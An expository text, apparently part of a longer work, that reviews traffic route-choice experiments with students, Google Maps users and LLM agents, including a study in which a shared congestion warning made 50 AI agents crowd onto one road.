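Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran twelve sessions with 18 students each, mostly from the University of Bonn. In each session, the students chose between a main road and a side road 200 times and earned more for shorter trips. A trip took $6+2n$ units of time on the main road and $12+3n$ on the side road, where $n$ is the number of drivers on that road. At equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. Selfish choices add almost no travel time here, since the best split, 11 and 7, lowers the total only from 540 to 539.

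In six sessions, students learned only their own travel time after each round, and on average 5.98 out of 18 took the side road. In the other six sessions, they also learned the travel time on the road they had not taken, and the average was 6.06. Both averages are very close to the equilibrium, but the traffic never settled. The number on the side road had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9, and four or five students typically changed roads from one round to the next. Seeing both travel times reduced the fluctuations only slightly.

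The fluctuations increased total travel time only slightly. If $s$ drivers take the side road, the total travel time is $756 - 66s + 5s^2$, so each unit of variance in $s$ adds 5 to the average total. A standard deviation of 1.7 adds about 15 to a total of 540, or 3%.

The students changed roads less often than they would have by choosing at random. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where each student takes the main road with a probability of 68%, they would have changed roads 72% more often. Their habits also differed. Selten and colleagues classified 44% of them as direct responders, who tended to change roads after a slow trip. Another 14% were contrary responders, who tended to change after a fast trip because they expected that road to attract a crowd. The rest fitted neither type. Students who changed roads more often earned less.

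### Braess's paradox in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can test Braess's paradox with a fixed number of drivers, unlike a road closure. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested the paradox on two networks with paid participants. In the simpler network, 18 people chose a route 40 times without an extra link and 40 times with it.

The simpler network had the same layout as the earlier example with 4,000 drivers. Each congestible segment cost 10 times its number of users, and the other two segments always cost 210 each. Without the link, nine people take each route at equilibrium and everyone pays 300. With the link, the new route over both congestible segments is always the cheapest, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and pays 360.

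Without the link, the participants split almost exactly in half on average. With it, an average of 14.8 of the 18 took the new route over the 40 rounds. The order of the two games made no difference. Rapoport and colleagues found that the paradox did not fade with practice, and that participants moved towards the equilibrium routes although their earnings fell sharply.

Later experiments suggest that people need little information to approach equilibrium. In a Braess experiment by Gisches and Rapoport, route choices approached equilibrium whether participants saw everyone's choices and payoffs or only their own payoff. *Route vs. Segment* (Mak, Gisches and Rapoport, 2014) tested a harder network with eight overlapping routes and congestion on all twelve segments. Ten groups of 18 students played for 50 rounds. Five groups chose a whole route at the start, and the other five chose one segment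 at a time after seeing how many people had reached each junction.

That network has more than 3.3 billion pure equilibria. All of them have the same number of people on each route and differ only in who takes which route, so a group could hardly agree on one without a coordinator. Yet the average number on each route approached the prediction early in both conditions. Students who chose a whole route in advance switched routes more often, but their switches largely cancelled out. A city planner could therefore predict the traffic on each road but not any one person's route.

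### Google's experiment in ten cities

Laboratory networks are small, and everyone in them knows the costs. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a test on real roads in ten large American cities. In each city, Google researchers chose about 100 regularly congested road segments. On some days, Google Maps treated these segments as more costly than usual and steered trips towards alternatives with similar travel times. On other days, it worked normally. The researchers alternated between the two over six months and compared the results.

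The change altered the recommended route for fewer than 2% of the observed trips. Median driving speed rose by about 2% on the chosen segments. On all the affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, the increase was about 0.35%, and 0.5% at the busiest times. Fuel use per unit of distance on the chosen segments fell by between 0.5% and 1%.

The extra cost in the app's calculations diverts drivers as a toll would, but without charging them. It affects only trips with a nearly equal alternative, so the diverted drivers lose little time, and drivers who don't use the app benefit too. The experiment shows that a coordinator can reduce congestion by directing a small share of the traffic, as the results on drivers who accept slightly slower routes had suggested.

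The Google experiment does not show whether ordinary traffic is at equilibrium. At equilibrium, the routes in use take similar times, but Google deliberately chose alternatives with similar times, so the similarity is not evidence of equilibrium. The researchers also did not find the best possible traffic pattern, so the gain is not an estimate of the price of anarchy. Alternating the treatment also gives other drivers little time to respond. If Google made the change permanent, some drivers might notice that the relieved segments had become faster and switch to them, reducing the gain.

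### How the history is written

A language model has no record of earlier rounds unless the prompt includes one, so the researcher has to decide how to describe those rounds. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing*, tested eight ways to describe them. They repeated the simpler Braess experiment, with the same costs and 40 rounds, using 18 copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

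The prompt contained either the full transcript of the earlier rounds, including the agent's own reasoning, or a short summary. It gave either the agent's payoffs or how far each payoff fell short of the best one available in that round. It included either everyone's choices or only the agent's own. The table shows how many of the 18 agents, on average, took the new route after the researchers added the link. In equilibrium, all 18 take it. The human average was 14.8.

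| Information about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, with everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, with own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Missed gains, with everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Missed gains, with own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The same model on the same network could look much less rational than people or slightly more rational, depending on the feedback it received. An agent shown its missed gain always saw zero when it took the new route, which made the best choice easy to recognise. An agent shown only its payoffs had to work out the best choice itself.

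Without the link, agents with full transcripts tended to crowd onto one route. On average, only about 15% of them took the less crowded route, compared with about 40% of agents with summaries. When the agents split 15 and 3, the average cost is 340, compared with 300 for an even split. With the link, agents who failed to find the new route generally helped the group by keeping costs below the equilibrium level.

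Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' explanations to see what went wrong. Agents with full transcripts often looked only at the latest round. Some correctly predicted that others would leave a crowded road, then decided to leave it too. These are informal observations from one model, but they show that the results of an experiment with language models depend on the researcher's prompt as well as the model.

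### Competing for limited capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a version of the El Farol problem in which three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource, such as electricity. If total requests exceed capacity, each agent that requested a unit loses a point and each agent that stayed out gains one. Otherwise, the gains and losses are reversed.

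The study covered 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. In the main comparison, four agents competed for two units. If each agent tossed a coin, overloads would occur in 31% of rounds. Overloads actually occurred in 54% of rounds with smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, and in 73% with larger ones, such as GPT-4. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make a shared system less safe.

The coin-toss benchmark is a demanding one, because agents that pursue their own points would not toss coins. Suppose each of the four requests a unit with probability $p$. A request succeeds if at most one of the other three also makes one, while staying out succeeds only if all three do. An agent is indifferent between the two when

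$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3$$

which gives $p \approx 0.65$. At this symmetric equilibrium, overloads occur in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested players who randomise, and only the larger ones did clearly worse. There is also a pure equilibrium with an overload in every round. If three agents request and one stays out, each of the three loses a point, but would also lose a point by withdrawing alone.

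The comparison between models is also uncertain because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, model size varied along with other settings, including the personalities they gave agents, such as "optimist" or "risk-averse". Personality alone had a large effect. When three agents competed for one unit, overloads occurred in 25% of rounds if all were risk-averse and in 89% if all were optimists.

Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with similar reasoning tend to make requests at the same time. If any two agents' decisions have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the number of requests $A$ among $N$ agents is

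$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = N p(1-p)\,\big[\,1 + (N-1)\rho\,\big]$$

The variance is a sum over all pairs of agents, and each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of different agents adds $\rho\,p(1-p)$, so even a weak correlation matters in a large group. With 50 agents and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is almost six times as high as it would be if the agents chose independently.

But agents with a shared personality probably caused overloads mainly by making too many requests, rather than by making correlated ones. By the study's measure of diversity, the typical correlation between two such agents was at most about 0.14. Three agents that each request a unit 80% of the time, independently of one another, overload a capacity of one in 90% of rounds. Similar agents can therefore cause congestion either by changing their requests together from round to round or by sharing a steady bias toward making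 requests.

### One warning and fifty agents

A larger experiment separates these two effects. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had AI agents commute on two identical roads. If $n$ of the $N$ commuters take a road, the trip takes

$$20 + 80\,\frac{n}{N}$$

minutes. An almost empty road takes about 20 minutes, a road with half the commuters takes 60, and a road with everyone on it takes 100.

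The main experiment used 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini with its extended reasoning turned off. The program assigned roads at random in the first round, and the agents chose for themselves in the next 59. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the last five days, and the prompt asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The agents could not communicate. They also received one of four daily messages:

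- **No report:** there was no traffic information.
- **Travel times:** the message gave yesterday's time on both roads.
- **Tip:** the message named the road that was less crowded yesterday.
- **Tip and warning:** the message added that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, so the road might become congested.

Ezaki and colleagues ran each version ten times. In the table, "the quieter road" means the one with fewer commuters in the previous round.

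| Message | Median travel time (minutes) | Agents choosing the quieter road | Agents changing roads each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | 96% | 99% |
| Travel times | 71 | 69% | 66% |
| Tip | 64 | 54% | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 4% | 7% |

The trip would take 60 minutes if the agents split evenly between the two roads, and would average 60.8 minutes if each agent tossed a coin. Without a report, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, much like the simultaneous movers in earlier sections. With only the tip, they split almost evenly. With both the tip and the warning, about 96% of them took the same road, and most of them stayed on it.

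The warning that others would move to the quieter road kept agents from moving there. If agents expect others to switch, they stay where they are, so the quieter road remains nearly empty and the next day's message recommends it again. In one run that Ezaki and colleagues examined, agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89% of their stated reasons. These statements may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

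This jam is far from an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes $20 + 80 \times 47/50 = 95.2$ minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and take $20 + 80 \times 4/50 = 26.4$ minutes, saving about 69 minutes. The only pure equilibria in this game are even splits, where switching would lengthen a trip from 60 minutes to 61.6. Ezaki and colleagues extended all ten runs to 100 rounds, and the jam persisted in every one.

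### Bias and variation

The cost rule makes it possible to divide the lost time exactly into a steady bias and variation from round to round. If a share $p$ of the commuters takes the first road, the average trip takes

$$p\,(20+80p) + (1-p)\,\big(20+80(1-p)\big) = 60 + 160\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)^2$$

minutes. Now let $f$ be the share choosing the quieter road. In any round $f$ equals either $p$ or $1-p$, so it is just as far from one half as $p$ is and can replace $p$ in the formula.

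Let $\bar f$ be the average of $f$ over all rounds and write

$$f - \tfrac12 = \big(\bar f - \tfrac12\big) + \big(f - \bar f\big)$$

When both sides are squared and averaged over rounds, the cross term disappears because $f - \bar f$ averages zero. This leaves

$$\text{average time} = 60 + 160\,\big(\bar f - \tfrac12\big)^2 + 160\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The second term is the cost of a steady bias towards or away from the quieter road, and the third is the cost of variation around that bias. The formula leaves out rounds that follow a tie, when neither road was quieter.

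With the warning, $\bar f$ is 0.04, and bias adds about 34 minutes while variation adds almost nothing. Without any report, $\bar f$ is 0.96 and bias again adds about 34 minutes. The crowd stays put in one case and switches every day in the other, but the agents are equally predictable in both. With travel times, bias adds about 6 minutes and variation about 5. With the tip alone, bias adds 0.4 minutes and variation about 4.

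Under the tip, the variance of $f$ is about five times what 50 independent coin tosses would give. By the formula for correlated choices, a correlation of about 0.09 between any two agents' choices would be enough to cause this. Under the warning, the variance is only slightly higher than it would be if each agent independently chose the quieter road 4% of the time. A test for correlated choices would therefore find almost nothing under the warning, where the agents' similarity does the most harm.

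Opposite biases can also cancel out. If 69% of agents choose the quieter road when given travel times and only 4% choose it when given the warning, warning about 30% of the agents should bring the overall share choosing it close to half. When Ezaki and colleagues warned 12 of the 50 agents and gave the others travel times, the median trip took 63.5 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. The simple mixture calculation predicts a shorter trip, 60.2 minutes, because it leaves out variation.

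### Other messages and models

The jam depended on the current message more than on the traffic already on the roads. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times halfway through a run, at least 96% of agents chose the quieter road in the next round. This moved the jam to the other road, and trips still took 94 to 100 minutes. Agents adjusted over several rounds, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes over rounds 36 to 50. When the researchers instead switched from travel times to the warning, no agent chose the quieter road in the first round after the switch.

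More information did not always help. Adding travel times to the warning cut the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the tip alone raised it from 64 to 80 minutes. The wording also affected the results. A stronger version of the warning put almost everyone on one road, one paraphrase had a similar effect to the original, and another reduced the average trip to 83 minutes.

The table gives average travel times for several models, each tested in five runs with 50 agents. Ezaki and colleagues call a run frozen if the split is very uneven, few agents change roads and the same road stays crowded for at least ten rounds.

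| Model and setting | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) | Choosing quieter road, tip | Choosing quieter road, tip and warning | Frozen runs with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 | 56% | 4% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 | 69% | 26% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 | 58% | 21% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 | 36% | 19% | 0 of 5 |
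| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 | 90 | 5% | 7% | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 | 26% | 13% | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 | 24% | 13% | 0 of 5 |

The warning made agents avoid the quieter road in every case except the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning level, which already avoided it with the tip alone. Reasoning helped GPT-6 Luna but harmed GPT-5.4 mini. When it reasoned, GPT-6 Luna apparently considered other drivers' behavior without being warned, since 88% of its stated reasons under the tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning.

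The number of frozen runs exaggerates some differences between models. Three of the Claude runs missed the definition of frozen only because slightly more than 20% of agents changed roads each round. The warning added little to travel times for Claude and Gemini, partly because their trips were already long without it. Their bias grew, but their choices varied less from round to round.

### People on the same roads

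In September 2026, Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online to play the same game for 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20. Six groups received travel times and six the tip and warning. The average trip took 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 with the tip and warning, about the same as with coin tosses. For groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents, the averages were 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

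Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents chose the quieter road less than 10% of the time, but only 11 of 120 people did. Some people regularly chose the quieter road and others regularly avoided it, and most kept their habits throughout the game. The two types roughly balanced, with an average of 51% on the quieter road. The mix resembles the direct and contrary responders whom Selten and colleagues found among students in Bonn.

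Another 240 people then played in 24 groups that also included agents, all with the tip and warning. They knew that some players were AI but not how many.

| Agents among 20 players | Average trip (minutes) | People's trips (minutes) | Agents' trips (minutes) | People choosing the quieter road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 | 65% |
| 10 | 62 | 57 | 67 | 83% |
| 15 | 71 | 44 | 80 | 91% |

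Most people found the road that the agents avoided. In the groups with 15 agents, 62% of people chose it at the start and 95% did by the last ten rounds. They did not need an accurate idea of how many players were AI. On average they estimated that AI made up 63% of the group when the true figure was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

If 15 agents all take one road, five people do best by taking the other. Trips then last 80 minutes on the first road and 40 on the second, for an average of 70. The groups' average came within about a minute of this limit. But the agents had the longer trips, while people gained from a road that the agents left almost empty. If such agents drove for real customers, those customers could have trips nearly twice as long as those of people who chose for themselves.

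Ezaki and colleagues note several limits. The game has only two identical roads and gives immediate feedback. The all-human and all-agent groups played at different times and had different incentives, since only people received a cash bonus for short trips. In the mixed experiment, groups that needed more people were filled first, so the groups could differ in ways other than their number of agents. In all eight comparisons, the split was more uneven with 15 agents than with five. This is strong evidence if the comparisons are independent, but some shared recruitment periods. If those that shared a period are counted as one observation, too few observations remain to reach the usual standard of significance.

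### Similar rules, wording or too little learning

Ezaki and colleagues attribute the jam to agents with similar decision rules reacting to the same message. The agents differed only slightly, and warning only some of them helped, which supports this explanation. But similarity alone does not cause a jam, because the same agents stayed close to an even split when given the tip. When similar agents share a bias, they lack the differences that would otherwise offset it.

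Using several models would not necessarily restore those differences. If GPT-5.4 mini, Claude and Gemini each ran a third of the agents and kept the tendencies they showed under the warning, about 10% of agents would choose the quieter road, and the average trip would still take about 86 minutes by the cost formula. A mixture of models helps only if some lean towards the quieter road and others away from it. Nobody has yet tested such a mixture in this game.

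The wording of the prompt also matters. One sentence added 30 minutes to the average trip, and when Goodyear and colleagues changed how they described past rounds, the same model went from far below the human result to above it. Wording may also explain part of the difference between people and agents in the road experiment, because every agent's prompt included a request to think about how others might react and the instructions for people did not. Removing that request from the agents' prompt, or adding it to the human instructions, would show how much it matters.

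A third possibility is that the agents learn too little from experience. The model does not change during the game, and an agent that never leaves the crowded road never experiences a fast trip. But missing information can't be the main problem, because the jam persisted when agents saw their full history, and most still avoided the quieter road when they saw the previous day's travel times on both roads.

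The agents' reactions to their own trips suggest more directly that they failed to learn. Under the warning, agents changed roads after only 3% of slow trips, while the few that had a fast trip almost always went back to the crowded road the next day. People in the mixed groups changed roads after 73% of slow trips and 22% of fast ones. Even a simple rule of repeating fast choices and abandoning slow ones would have moved some agents off the crowded road, although a whole group following it in step could start switching back and forth together.
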